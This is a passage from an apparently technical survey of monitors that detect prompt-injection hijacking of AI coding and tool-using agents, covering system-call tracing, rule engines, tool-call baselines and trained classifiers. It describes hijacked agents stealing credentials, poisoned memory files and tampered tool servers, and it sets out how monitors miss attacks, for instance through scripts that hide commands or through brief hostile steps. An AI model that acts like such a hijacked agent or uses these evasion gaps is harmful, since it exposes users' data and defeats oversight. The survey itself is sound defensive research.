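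Agents inside code editors are harder to monitor. Cursor, for example, encrypts its traffic in a program file with the function names removed, and its messages use a binary format that AgentSight can't interpret. AgentSight reads Cursor's saved session files instead, so it depends on Cursor to keep an accurate record. NVIDIA describes a similar gap in its monitoring tool, NeMo Relay. Cursor can report its tool calls and shell commands to NeMo Relay, but its exchanges with the model don't automatically pass through it.

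A long-running service may have started before the recorder. The recorder can look up the service's existing child processes, as Argus does, but it has no record of what they did before it started. Tracing a command back through its parent processes is also less useful if one service handles several conversations, because the trace identifies the service but not the conversation that led to the command.

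Browser agents do much of their work inside the browser. If an agent clicks a button that sends a payment, the system calls show encrypted network traffic but not the click. Kashyap and colleagues therefore exclude browser agents from Argus's scope. System calls on the agent's machine also miss what tools do on remote servers, though probes on the agent's messages can still record what it asked a tool to do and what the tool returned.

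Agents that work together sometimes share a process tree. AgentSight could follow its six coding agents because they were sub-agents of Claude Code, and ActPlane can apply separate rules to each branch of a tree. But when independent agents communicate through a network connection or a shared folder, Argus monitors each agent's tree separately and can't connect a secret that one agent reads to an upload by another.

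Nearly all of this work is on Linux. Kashyap and colleagues say that macOS has no comparable facility and that eBPF for Windows lacks the tracing functions they need. AgentSight uses saved session files instead on both systems.

*Intercepting Prompt Injection at the Syscall Level* describes an attempt to get around this on macOS. The software loads a library into Claude Code that intercepts its requests to open and read files, to scan instruction files for planted text before the model reads them. The interception stopped working when Claude Code changed from Node.js to a program built with Bun. macOS silently blocked the library from loading into the new program, which also used different variants of the file functions. The developer found workarounds, but one involves re-signing Claude Code after every update.

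## Fixed rules and statistical baselines over system calls

After a recorder produces a trace, other software has to determine whether it shows an attack. Two methods for this are much older than AI agents. One builds a baseline, a description of normal behaviour, and flags departures from it. The other uses written rules describing behaviour that should not happen and flags any match.

### Short sequences of calls

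*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) built a baseline from the order in which a program makes its system calls. The method recorded the program during normal use and stored each pair of calls that occurred within a few calls of each other, along with the distance between them. It then counted the pairs in a new trace that were missing from the store. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) stored short sequences of calls instead of pairs.

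Suppose a small program reads its settings, requests a message from a server and saves the reply. A normal run makes ten calls:

`openat, read, close, connect, sendto, recvfrom, openat, write, close, exit_group`

A three-call window that moves one call at a time gives eight sequences. The first is `openat, read, close`, the second is `read, close, connect`, and so on. All eight go into the store.

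Now suppose the server's reply exploits a bug that makes the program start another process when it would normally open a file:

`openat, read, close, connect, sendto, recvfrom, clone, write, close, exit_group`

The single changed call falls within three of the eight windows. None of those three sequences is in the store, so the mismatch rate is 3/8, or 37.5%.

The method ignores the arguments of each call. If the program opened the user's private key instead of its settings and sent the key to an attacker's server, it could make the same ten calls in the same order and produce a mismatch rate of zero.

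Forrest and colleagues tested their version on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 messages designed to cover its normal uses, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. About 1,500 stored pairs were enough to describe these calls, and almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000. Other programs looked very different from sendmail, with between 5% and 32% of the patterns in their traces missing from sendmail's store when the window was six calls.

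Attacks on sendmail stood out less, with 0.3% to 4.2% new patterns. A harmless fault, a mail-forwarding loop between two accounts, scored 1.8%, six times the score of the weakest attack, so a high score indicated unusual behaviour but not necessarily an attack. The test also couldn't measure false alarms in daily use, because the messages were artificial and the store already held every pattern they produced.

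In practice, a store will always lack some harmless sequences, so Hofmeyr and colleagues also counted the positions in which each new sequence differed from the closest stored one. In the example above, each new sequence differs in one position out of three. With sequences of ten calls, most of the successful attacks they tried included at least one sequence that differed in five to seven positions. The weakest attack sometimes included none that differed in more than two.

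### Why agents are harder to baseline

Forrest and colleagues expected their method to work for two reasons. A program's code doesn't change while it runs, so the order of its calls varies little over a short stretch. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the program will also probably make it do something it doesn't normally do. Hofmeyr and colleagues added that system programs such as mail servers do a narrower range of things than users, whose habits also change.

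An agent is more like a user than like a mail server. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), who recorded the system calls of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI for the security company Sysdig, make the same comparison in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, because an agent can start any program that its user can, and which ones it starts depends on the prompt. The agent may also write a new script and run it a few seconds later. That script has no earlier runs to build a baseline from, and a baseline for Python in general would have to cover every script that Python might run.

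A detector could still keep a store for each ordinary program that the agent starts, such as git or curl, since the code of these programs is fixed. But a prompt injection doesn't need to exploit a flaw in any of them. When a hijacked agent pipes a credentials file into curl, cat prints a file and curl transfers data, as they always do. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who had taken over another user's account. A hijacked agent is similar, because it has the user's permissions and works through programs that behave normally.

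Baselines also go out of date. Hofmeyr and colleagues tied each store to a particular version and configuration of a program. Claude Code's move from Node.js to Bun would probably have changed the system calls its main process makes enough to require a new store, even if users noticed no difference.

### Sequence models on ACE

King and colleagues tested several modern models on ACE's raw system calls. The model closest to the 1996 method is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. It learned from harmless sessions to predict the next call, and it gave high scores to sessions with many calls it had not predicted. The other models learned from both harmless and malicious sessions. King and colleagues divided the attacks into seven families, tested each model on each family in turn with that family left out of the training data, and averaged the seven results.

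| Model | What it reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Calls in order | 0.517 |
| BERT over windows | Calls in order within each window | 0.553 |
| Set Transformer over calls | Calls without their order | 0.576 |
| Set Transformer over events | Calls with their paths, addresses and results, without their order | 0.578 |
| BERT over a summary | Number of calls of each kind, number of paths, and lists of addresses and temporary files | 0.836 |

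The four models that read raw calls did little better than chance. On attacks that persist into later sessions or tamper with logs, the LSTM scored 0.383, so given an attack session and a harmless one, it usually rated the harmless one as more unusual. The margin of error for that attack family is wide, but the LSTM's highest score on any family was only 0.680.

King and colleagues conclude that session totals carry the useful information and that the order of calls adds nothing. The results support the first claim better than the second. All four raw-call models failed, whether or not they kept the order, so comparing them reveals little about what a better sequence model could find. ACE also recorded only 15 kinds of call, while Forrest and colleagues recorded every call on a system that had about 180. None of the models kept a separate baseline for each program, whereas the original method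 did.

Besides its totals, the summary listed the addresses that each session contacted. The attacks in ACE send data to addresses from three ranges reserved for documentation, which a real attacker would not use, so some of the 0.836 may come from a clue that wouldn't exist outside the test.

### What the totals show

The simplest baseline is a count. If harmless sessions rarely start more than a certain number of programs, a monitor can flag any session that does. The table gives a fuller set of King and colleagues' counts for ACE, with the harmless figure before the malicious one in each cell.

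| Count per session | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program starts (execve) | 7 / 7 | 24 / 26 | 63 / 23,453 |
| New processes (clone) | 30 / 30 | 56 / 91 | 420 / 23,493 |
| Connections (connect) | 29 / 31 | 51 / 67 | 259 / 93,907 |
| Network sends (sendto) | 24 / 28 | 75 / 74 | 241 / 251 |
| Distinct paths under /tmp | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 37 / 29,961 |

Several details support the earlier suggestion that resource-exhaustion attacks cause the large differences, which are almost all at the 99th percentile. ACE has 109 sessions with these attacks, about 8% of its malicious sessions and more than enough to fill the top 1%. ACE's sessions had a default time limit of three minutes, and 23,453 program starts in that time would be about 130 per second, which suggests a loop. The 99th-percentile counts for execve and clone are also nearly equal, as they would be if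 a shell kept starting one new process for each command. This explanation is still an inference, because King and colleagues don't break the counts down by type of attack.

The sendto figures point the same way. Uploading a stolen file requires a program to send data, but the two groups made almost the same number of sendto calls even at the 99th percentile. (Programs can also send data with write, which this row doesn't count.)

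ACE's labels may also explain some of the gap, because a test for whether an attack took effect can require a minimum number of program starts.

These figures show the limits of a simple threshold. A monitor that flagged every session with more than 63 program starts would flag about 1% of ACE's harmless sessions and at most 10% of its malicious ones, because 90% of the malicious sessions started 26 programs or fewer. Most of the malicious sessions it caught would probably be exhaustion attacks.

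The threshold also wouldn't work well on other machines. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded a coding session that started 64 programs in ten seconds, while the developer saw a single response. That is above the 99th percentile for ACE's harmless sessions, half of which started seven programs or fewer. A large software build can start thousands.

### Falco's rules

A rule engine needs no record of normal behaviour because it compares events with conditions written by people. Falco, a widely used open-source rule engine for Linux, reads events from the kernel and raises an alert with the details when one meets a condition, such as an unexpected program opening a password file.

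Falco's default pack has about 100 rules. King and colleagues adapted those that could work with ACE's recorded calls and ran them on every session. At least one rule matched in every session, harmless or malicious, so treating any match as an alarm would detect every attack but have a 100% false positive rate.

They then scored each session by how many different rules matched. The mean AUROC was 0.565 when they divided the sessions into five mixed groups and 0.572 when they grouped them by attack family, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Falco doesn't learn from examples, so the two figures are averages over different divisions of much the same data. By family, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 for persistence and log tampering to 0.78 for resource exhaustion.

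The rules failed because they are based on how servers normally behave. A web server that starts a shell is probably under attack, but Claude Code starts shells as part of its routine work. The rule against starting shells matched in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. The rule against reading sensitive files, which covers `/etc/passwd`, matched in every session, and the rule against creating hidden files matched in 99.9% of harmless ones.

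Two rules did separate the groups slightly. Connections to an unusual port appeared in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones. Connections to the reserved address ranges appeared in 2.7% of malicious sessions and no harmless ones, but that difference comes from how King and colleagues built their attacks.

This test used Falco's default rules, which users normally adjust to their own systems. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote four types of rule for coding agents. The rules detect the installation of an agent, another program opening the agent's configuration folder, the agent reading sensitive files, and startup options that switch off the agent's safety controls. Only the rule on sensitive files would respond directly to the kind of theft that attackers often request through injected instructions. Hernández and Lo Prete say they tuned the rules on real workloads but give no detection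 or false positive rates.

### Prempti

On 12 May 2026, the Falco project released Prempti, which applies Falco's rule engine to a coding agent's tool calls. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, Prempti intercepts each call before it runs and passes it to Falco. Depending on the rules, the call is allowed, denied or referred to the user, and if it is denied, the agent receives a message explaining why. A monitoring mode records the verdicts without acting on them, so that users can adjust the rules before enforcing them.

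The rules can refer to the name of the tool, the command, the file path and the agent's working folder. One of CNCF's examples denies any shell command that pipes text into another shell, a common way to run code from the internet without saving it. The rule applies when the tool is Bash and the command contains one of several strings, such as `| bash`.

Prempti's default rules deny access to `~/.aws/`, so they should stop the command in the failing-test example, where the agent pipes a credentials file into curl. They would also deny access if the user had asked the agent to repair that file. A denial therefore shows that the agent tried to do something forbidden, but not whether an attacker, the user or the model's own mistake was responsible. For files outside the project folder, Prempti by default asks the user, who may know whether the access makes sense.

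Unlike most kernel monitors, Prempti runs without root access and works on macOS and Windows as well as Linux, but it collects much less information than they do. According to Falco's *Introducing Prempti*, it intercepts the tool calls that the agent declares but not the system calls that follow. If the agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the compiler command and the name of the new program, but not which files that program opens. It would also miss a theft inside a tampered MCP server.

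Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* describes Prempti as an experimental preview and advises using it with a sandbox. CNCF describes a demonstration in which Prempti blocked an agent from reading and writing in forbidden locations. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but it does not measure how often the default rules would interrupt legitimate work.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

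A detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 5% is much better than Falco's default rules, but most of its alarms are false even when 1 session in 100 is malicious. The share of false alarms rises as attacks become rarer. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and attackers hijack 1 in 1,000. The same detector would catch 9 of the 10 hijacked sessions and flag about 500 harmless ones, so only about 1.8% of its alarms would be real.

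In general, if *p* is the share of sessions under attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. With the same *p* and *d*, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.09%, or 9 false alarms a day. If the detection rate rose to 100% but the false positive rate stayed at 5%, about 98% of alarms would still be false.

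The threshold of 63 program starts would do even worse. Its false positive rate of about 1% would produce around 100 false alarms a day, and it would catch at most one of the ten attacks.

Host intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in a computer's own logs, had a problem with false alarms before AI agents existed. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard test set in which fewer than 50 of more than 800,000 processes, files and other items are malicious. On the collection that includes this set, only 0.58% of the items flagged by Flash, a recent detector, were malicious, and 0.40% of those flagged by another, MAGIC. An analyst using Flash would have to examine about 170 flagged items, on average, to find a malicious one.

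Sun and colleagues' own system, SHIELD, picks out suspicious periods in the log and has a language model investigate them. It did better on the same collection, reaching 98%, but scored 69% on another. These collections contain conventional intrusions, so the results don't show how well SHIELD would work on agents, whose harmless behaviour is more varied.

Hofmeyr and colleagues point out that several independent layers of detection make an attack less likely to escape them all, but that each layer adds its own false alarms. They therefore preferred a detector that missed some attacks to one that raised too many alarms. An attacker who knows what behaviour a detector treats as normal can also try to imitate that behaviour, which would lower the detection rate further.

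To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below the 0.09% target, a tester would also need about 3,300 independent harmless sessions, even if the detector raised no false alarms on them. ACE has 1,225. A detector that raised no false alarms on those could still have a false positive rate of about 0.24%, and at that rate only about 27% of the alarms in this example would be real.

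## Comparing an agent's tool calls with its past behaviour

System calls vary widely between sessions, partly because one tool call can start almost any program. There are fewer tool calls than system calls, and an agent built for a single job tends to make them in a similar order each time. Several detectors therefore learn a baseline from tool calls.

Suppose a shop has an agent that handles complaints. An employee asks it to deal with one, and it makes three calls:

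`read_email → find_order → issue_refund`

In past sessions, the agent took the order number from the customer's email, and the refund amount and card number from the order record. A detector can store this as a graph that records which tool followed which and where each argument came from.

If the agent goes straight from reading the email to issuing the refund, the detector flags the session because that step is not in the graph. It also flags a session in which the calls come in the usual order but the card number comes from the email, because the customer may have planted an instruction to pay a different card.

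The graph doesn't reveal the attack if the email persuades the agent to refund an order that is too old to qualify, because the agent makes the same three calls and takes every argument from its usual source. The detector would also raise a false alarm if the employee typed in the details of an order missing from the database, because the agent would have a good reason to skip the lookup.

### TraceAegis

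*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns only from normal sessions. It reads the log of a gateway that passes messages between the agent and its MCP servers, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up a list of symptom keywords, gets recommended departments from a triage tool, and fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch the two checklists in either order. To allow for this, TraceAegis gives each tool a level. It starts with the earliest position at which the tool appears in any recorded session, then adjusts the levels until they fit all the sessions. Tools on the same level can be called in any order. TraceAegis then splits the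 session into two shorter paths, one leading to orthopaedics and the other to psychiatry.

A language model writes a rule for each kind of path. For example, if knee pain led to orthopaedics in one session and arm pain did in another, the rule lists both as reasons to go there. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar path. If every path is familiar, a language model compares the details of the session with the rules, and TraceAegis flags any mismatch. It labels each session normal or abnormal and doesn't give a score.

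Liu and colleagues recorded 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests. Half of the abnormal sessions followed unfamiliar paths after an improper request from the user or a malicious reply from a tool. The other half followed a familiar path for the wrong reason, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. A faulty triage tool could cause that error without any attacker, so the results measure how well TraceAegis detects abnormal sessions, only some of which involve injection.

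TraceAegis, using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, caught 96% of abnormal sessions in the clinic data and 93% in the purchasing data. Liu and colleagues don't give false positive rates, but their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing. At those rates, most alarms would be false wherever attacks are rare.

Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the sessions without its learned rules. DeepSeek-V3 alone caught 78% of the abnormal clinic sessions and 76% of the purchasing ones, with implied false positive rates of 5% and 4%. For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught more abnormal sessions than DeepSeek-V3 but also raised more false alarms. When they removed the levels from TraceAegis, the implied false positive rate for the clinic agent rose to about 49%, because the rules mixed up visits to different departments.

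Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, and it caught 132 of 140 altered call sequences. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running the checks the report depended on. This is a more realistic test of injection, but they give no false positive rate for it.

### Agent-Sentry and its intent check

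*AGENT-SENTRY* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns from attacks as well as normal sessions. It examines a tool call before it runs, but only if the tool changes something, for example by sending money or deleting an email. It records which tools the agent had already used to gather information, which action came before, and whether each argument came from the user's request or from an earlier tool result. To find the source of an argument, it searches for matching text, such as the same bank account number in a file the agent has read. It then discards the argument values, so payments of two different bills can count as the same pattern.

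Agent-Sentry allows a call if its pattern has appeared only in normal sessions and blocks it if the pattern has appeared only in attacks. If the pattern has appeared in both, or in neither, a second language model judges whether the call would help with the user's request.

This second model receives the user's request, the earlier tool calls and the proposed call. It does not receive the web pages, emails or files that the agent has read, so an instruction planted in them can't reach it directly. However, a hijacked agent could copy the attacker's text into a call's arguments, and the second model would then read that text if it receives the arguments.

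Keeping retrieved content out of the second model's input also limits what that model can judge. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the second model can't read the bill, so it can't tell whether the account number belongs to the supplier or to an attacker who altered the file.

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on 1,455 normal traces and 5,278 attack traces from simulated banking, Slack, travel and office agents. They derived these from AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark, and added tasks and attacks. They had Agent-Sentry learn from 50% to 100% of the traces and tested it on all of them each time.

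| Share of traces learned | Normal traces blocked | Attacks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.5% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 5.4% | 9.5% |

The last row shows how Agent-Sentry performs on traces it has already learned. It performs considerably worse on new ones. If it blocked 5.4% of the learned normal traces in every test, it must have blocked roughly a third of the new normal traces to get the results in the other two rows.

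More data also let slightly more attacks through. As Agent-Sentry learned more normal traces, some patterns that had appeared only in attacks turned up in normal work too, so it could no longer block them automatically. Even after it had learned from all the data, the graphs were not enough to classify 62% of the banking traces, 70% of the Slack traces, 27% of the travel traces and 23% of the office traces. Attacks got through more often in the two areas with the most unclassified traces, with 13% succeeding in banking and 19% in Slack, compared with 2% in travel and 4% in office work.

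The intent check alone allowed 19.0% of attacks and blocked 9.0% of normal traces, so adding the graphs lowered both rates, at least on traces that Agent-Sentry had already learned.

Sequeira and colleagues also ran Agent-Sentry on AgentDojo itself, alongside two other defences. Progent enforces hand-written rules on tool calls, and CaMeL separates the model that plans the task from the model that reads untrusted text.

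| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 47.7% | 4.0 s |
| Agent-Sentry | 76.3% | 3.7% | 7.9 s |
| Progent | 73.2% | 5.4% | 4.3 s |
| CaMeL | 37.1% | 0.0% | 26.6 s |

Agent-Sentry offers the best compromise here between completing tasks and stopping attacks. However, its own traces come from AgentDojo, so it had probably learned from tasks very similar to those it was tested on.

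### Skynet

TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry both suit agents with a narrow job. In *SKYNET*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to cover many kinds of work with one detector, which also learns only from normal sessions. Skynet turns a session into a graph of steps. The links show the order of the steps, the flow of data, and any messages or handovers between agents. Two neural networks then convert the graph into a list of numbers. One encodes what each step was, including the tool and whether it succeeded, and the other encodes how the steps connect.

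Skynet trains the networks without examples of attacks by making altered copies of normal sessions. Some changes are harmless, such as swapping two independent steps. Others break a pattern that normal sessions follow, for instance by taking data from the wrong source or extending a loop of retries. The networks learn to assign similar numbers to a session and its harmless copies, and different numbers to the broken ones.

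Skynet then sorts the normal sessions into 150 clusters and scores a new session by its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre:

*S*(*G*) = min over *k* of ‖*z*(*G*) − *c*ₖ‖²

Here *z*(*G*) is the list of numbers for session *G*, and *c*ₖ is the centre of cluster *k*. With only two numbers per session and centres at (1, 1) and (5, 5), a session at (1, 2) would have squared distances of 1 and 25, so its score would be 1. Skynet flags a session if its score exceeds a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set so that fewer than 1% of training sessions would exceed it. Separate clusters matter because normal work takes many forms, and detection fell from 95% to 66% with a single centre.

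Zhang and colleagues trained Skynet on 4,494 normal sessions and tested it on 562 other normal sessions. It flagged 5 of them, a false positive rate of 0.89%, though the true rate could be nearly 2%. The abnormal sessions came from three public collections. The table gives the share of these that each detector caught.

| Detector | False positive rate | Agent-SafetyBench (111 sessions) | AgentErrorBench (200) | ATBench (497) |
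|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | 0.9% | 100% | 100% | 82.7% |
| F-GAE | 2.1% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 84.3% |
| TraceAegis | 3.4% | 96.4% | 94.5% | 34.6% |
| Guardian | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 18.3% |
| TopoGCL | 4.8% | 98.2% | 86.0% | 12.9% |
| CoLA | 5.9% | 100% | 7.0% | 50.3% |
| GuardAgent | 0.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

F-GAE, TopoGCL and CoLA are general methods for finding unusual graphs. F-GAE caught slightly more of ATBench than Skynet did, but its false positive rate was more than twice as high. Small differences between detectors may only reflect variation between training runs, because two runs of Skynet caught 89% and 95% of the three collections combined.

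AgentErrorBench contains ordinary failures, such as poor plans and hallucinations, that involve no attacker. Skynet flagged all of them, so an operator can't tell from a Skynet alarm whether someone hijacked the agent or the agent made a mistake. ATBench is more relevant to context poisoning. Skynet caught 47 of the 52 ATBench sessions with injected tool descriptions but only 57 of the 77 (74%) with indirect prompt injection, its lowest score on any of the benchmark's eight sources of risk. Zhang and colleagues attribute this low score to how closely the indirect injection sessions resemble normal ones.

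The test also has a serious weakness, because Skynet could have scored well partly by detecting unfamiliar kinds of task. All the normal sessions came from simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, while most of the abnormal sessions came from collections with other kinds of task. ATBench also contains safe sessions, as *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) points out, but they didn't count towards the false positive rate. Running Skynet on them would show whether it can tell an attack from an unfamiliar but harmless task.

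### Fraud signals and attack stages

Some detectors look for signs of an attack as well as departures from normal behaviour. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) borrows its method from payment fraud detection. Before each action, the detector calculates 42 features of the session so far, such as whether the agent is emailing a new address and how many turns ago it read a sensitive file. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, turns these features into a risk score.

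Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 sessions from templates and kept 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. The detector had an AUROC of 0.97. At the chosen threshold, 90% of its alarms were correct, and it raised an alarm at 66% of the points where it should have. Those points included early turns of an attack, before anything suspicious had happened, and the detector still stopped 92% of attacks before they did any harm. Each check took 4.6 milliseconds. The best text classifier they compared it with read the last three turns, took about 43 milliseconds and stopped 77% of attacks.

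However, the features closely match the test attacks. In one attack template, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails it to an outsider, and one feature measures the gap between those two events. The result shows that the detector can find patterns its designers had in mind, but not how well it would detect attacks they didn't anticipate.

*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a detector based on six stages of an attack: reconnaissance, building trust, injection, escalation, spreading to other systems, and sending data out. It would use a hidden Markov model to infer the sequence of stages, which can't be observed directly, from the agent's tool calls, each described by 20 features. Five rules would then flag suspicious progress through the stages over the last ten calls.

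ChainWatch is only a design, so it has no measured detection or false positive rate. Narayan and colleagues worked through five known attacks by hand, including the GitHub issue attack. In that attack, the agent lists repositories, reads an issue, reads a file and opens a pull request, at which point ChainWatch would raise a critical alert. But an agent fixing a bug reported in an issue may make the same four calls. To tell the two apart, ChainWatch would have to distinguish planted instructions from the instructions that genuine bug reports often contain.

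### When the baseline goes out of date

All of these baselines need examples of the agent's normal work, and a new agent has none. A detector that starts too early can block normal work. Agent-Sentry blocked one normal trace in five after learning from half the collection. The examples also have to be free of attacks, because if an attack goes unnoticed while the detector is learning, the detector will treat the same attack as normal later.

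A change in the agent's job has a similar effect. If the shop let its agent offer replacements as well as refunds, every replacement would follow an unfamiliar path. TraceAegis would flag them all until someone updated its baseline. Agent-Sentry would send them to its intent check, which could allow those that matched the employee's request.

Detectors that identify tools by name have particular trouble with new tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that counts how often the agent calls each known tool. If a session uses only new tools, every count is zero, so the detector can't distinguish a harmless session from a hijacked one. A detector can instead use features that don't depend on names, such as the number of different tools or the share of calls that write data. The paper also notes that Liu and colleagues didn't test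 TraceAegis under any such change in tools.

The model behind the agent may also change, sometimes without the operator's knowledge. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can update a hosted model without changing the address or version that customers use. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the operator has built and checked a new baseline. This is safer than relying on the old baseline, but it requires the operator to know about the change.

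The best measurement of this problem comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours someone planted in an agent. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) used 1,198 traces from six models. Detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model whose traces they were trained on and 49.2% accurate on the others, which is no better than guessing if half the traces contained a backdoor. Adding the model's identity to the detector's input raised accuracy to 90.6% across all six, but that presumably requires traces from each model. Much of the drop in accuracy between models came from differences in timing, so a baseline that uses only the order of calls might work better on a new model.

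### Whether artificial attacks resemble real ones

Researchers have few recordings of real hijacked agents, so they generate attacks, and a detector trained on these may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of signs of hijacking. Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured this in AgentDrift, their collection of 12,536 sessions written by a language model. They built a predictor that ignored the agent's behaviour and looked only at the fictional user, company and contacts in each test session. It guessed the most common class among training sessions with the same details. It was 86.1% accurate, compared with 55.8% for always choosing the larger class. One fictional web domain appeared in 28.9% of the injected texts.

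A simple classifier was trained on six features, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious words. One feature counted calls to tools with words such as "send" or "delete" in their names, but none used the order of the calls. The classifier caught 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent worked for the attacker until the end of the session. It caught only 8.2% of those in which the agent took one or two hostile steps and then returned to its task, and 23.1% of those in which the agent carried on normally for a while before taking a single hostile step. Its false positive rate on ordinary harmless sessions was 10.5%.

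A detection rate therefore depends heavily on the kinds of attack in the test. An attacker who wants to avoid notice has good reason to let the agent finish its task, so a test of mostly complete takeovers would make a detector look better than it is. Pinjari and Saint-Germain haven't tested whether detectors trained on AgentDrift work on real sessions.

### What a single shell command can hide

Tool-call baselines work best when each tool does one thing. A call to `issue_refund` can only issue a refund, but a shell call can do almost anything. In the failing-test example, the agent steals the credentials with one shell command. The theft appears in a graph of tool order as another shell call, and a harmless coding session may contain dozens.

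The command is an argument of the call, so a detector can also examine it, and this command names the credentials file. But if the agent puts the same commands in a script and runs `sh build.sh`, the detector receives only the script's name, as Prempti would. Agent-Sentry could correctly match that name to a file the agent had read and still have no record of what the script did.

This gap affects a common kind of attack, since `execute_command` appears more often than any other tool in AgentDrift's hijacked steps (1,413 of 12,349). Sequeira and colleagues designed Agent-Sentry for agents with a specific purpose, such as a bank's assistant, and its four test domains don't include coding. If a coding agent does most of its work through a shell, its list of tool calls may look much the same in every session, while the system calls would still show the script opening the credentials file and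 connecting to an outside server.

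## Trained classifiers on system-call and application-level evidence

System calls show what a script does, but they don't include the user's request or the tool descriptions. King and colleagues built ACE to measure how much application-level and kernel-level evidence each help a detector, and whether the two work better together. They tested ten detectors on each kind of evidence separately and on both combined.

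### ACE's sessions and features

ACE's 4,047 sessions cover 17 threat models. One is tampering with MCP servers, for which King and colleagues edited the source code of 31 real servers by hand. Each of the other 16 combines an entry point with an attack that uses the agent's built-in tools, such as a poisoned memory file that tells the agent to send out credentials. Harmless sessions used the same kinds of tool without the tampering. Every session ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Half of the sessions took less than nine seconds, so ACE represents short tasks better than long programming sessions.

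King and colleagues turned each session into a row of 86 numbers, 57 from the system calls and 29 from the application-level record.

Most of the kernel features are based on counts. For each of 14 system calls, the row contains the number of calls, the logarithm of that number, and the call's share of all calls in the session. The logarithm keeps a few extreme sessions from dominating by turning 7 program starts into 2.1 and 23,453 into 10.1. The share distinguishes a short session that mostly starts programs from a long one that starts just as many among thousands of other calls. Three more features are the session's total number of calls, the logarithm of that total, and the number of different kinds of call.

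Eight features combine these counts. For example, the ratio of writes to reads rises when programs output more data than they take in, as they may during data theft. Another feature is the smaller of the file-write and file-deletion counts, so it is high only if a session has many of both. The last four count distinct network addresses, distinct outside addresses, distinct paths, and distinct paths under `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files.

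None of these features identifies a particular file or address. In the failing-test example, where the agent pipes a credentials file into curl, the theft would add an openat call for the credentials, two program starts and an outside address, along with the library files that cat and curl open. The row would be much the same if cat had opened a README file. A detector that uses these features has to recognise an attack from the overall pattern of activity in the session, but an attacker can't evade it by renaming a file or moving to a new server.

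The 29 application features mostly describe the form of the text. Four cover the user's request, including its length. Ten cover the tool descriptions, including how often they use imperative wording and whether a tool has input fields not found in any harmless server in the training data. The other 15 cover the tool calls and their results, including the number of errors and the number of words in the results that appeared in neither the request nor the descriptions. None measures whether a tool call suits the user's request, which Agent-Sentry uses its second language model to judge.

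### The detectors and the two tests

AdaBoost, like XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. Each tree sorts sessions by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a session contacted more than 15 outside addresses, and the detector adds up the results.

TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on other tables. They take both the labelled ACE sessions and the new sessions as input, and predict labels for the new ones without further training.

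The remaining six detectors are language models, which take text as input instead of the row of numbers. Their application-level evidence is the tool descriptions and the transcript, and their kernel-level evidence is a short summary that gives the count of each system call and the number of distinct paths, and lists the network addresses and the paths under `/tmp`. King and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a prompt containing descriptions of common attacks and 14 labelled example sessions. They fine-tuned the other three, two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on ACE sessions to classify sessions as benign or malicious.

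King and colleagues tested the classifiers on known and held-out attacks. For known attacks, they divided the sessions into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so every kind of attack appeared in the training data. For held-out attacks, they left one of the seven attack families out of training at a time, as they did with the sequence models, and also moved harmless sessions that used the same tools into the test set.

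The second test better indicates how a detector will handle a new attack. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) applies a similar principle to detectors that read tool calls, by keeping its test tasks out of the training data.

### Scores on known and held-out attacks

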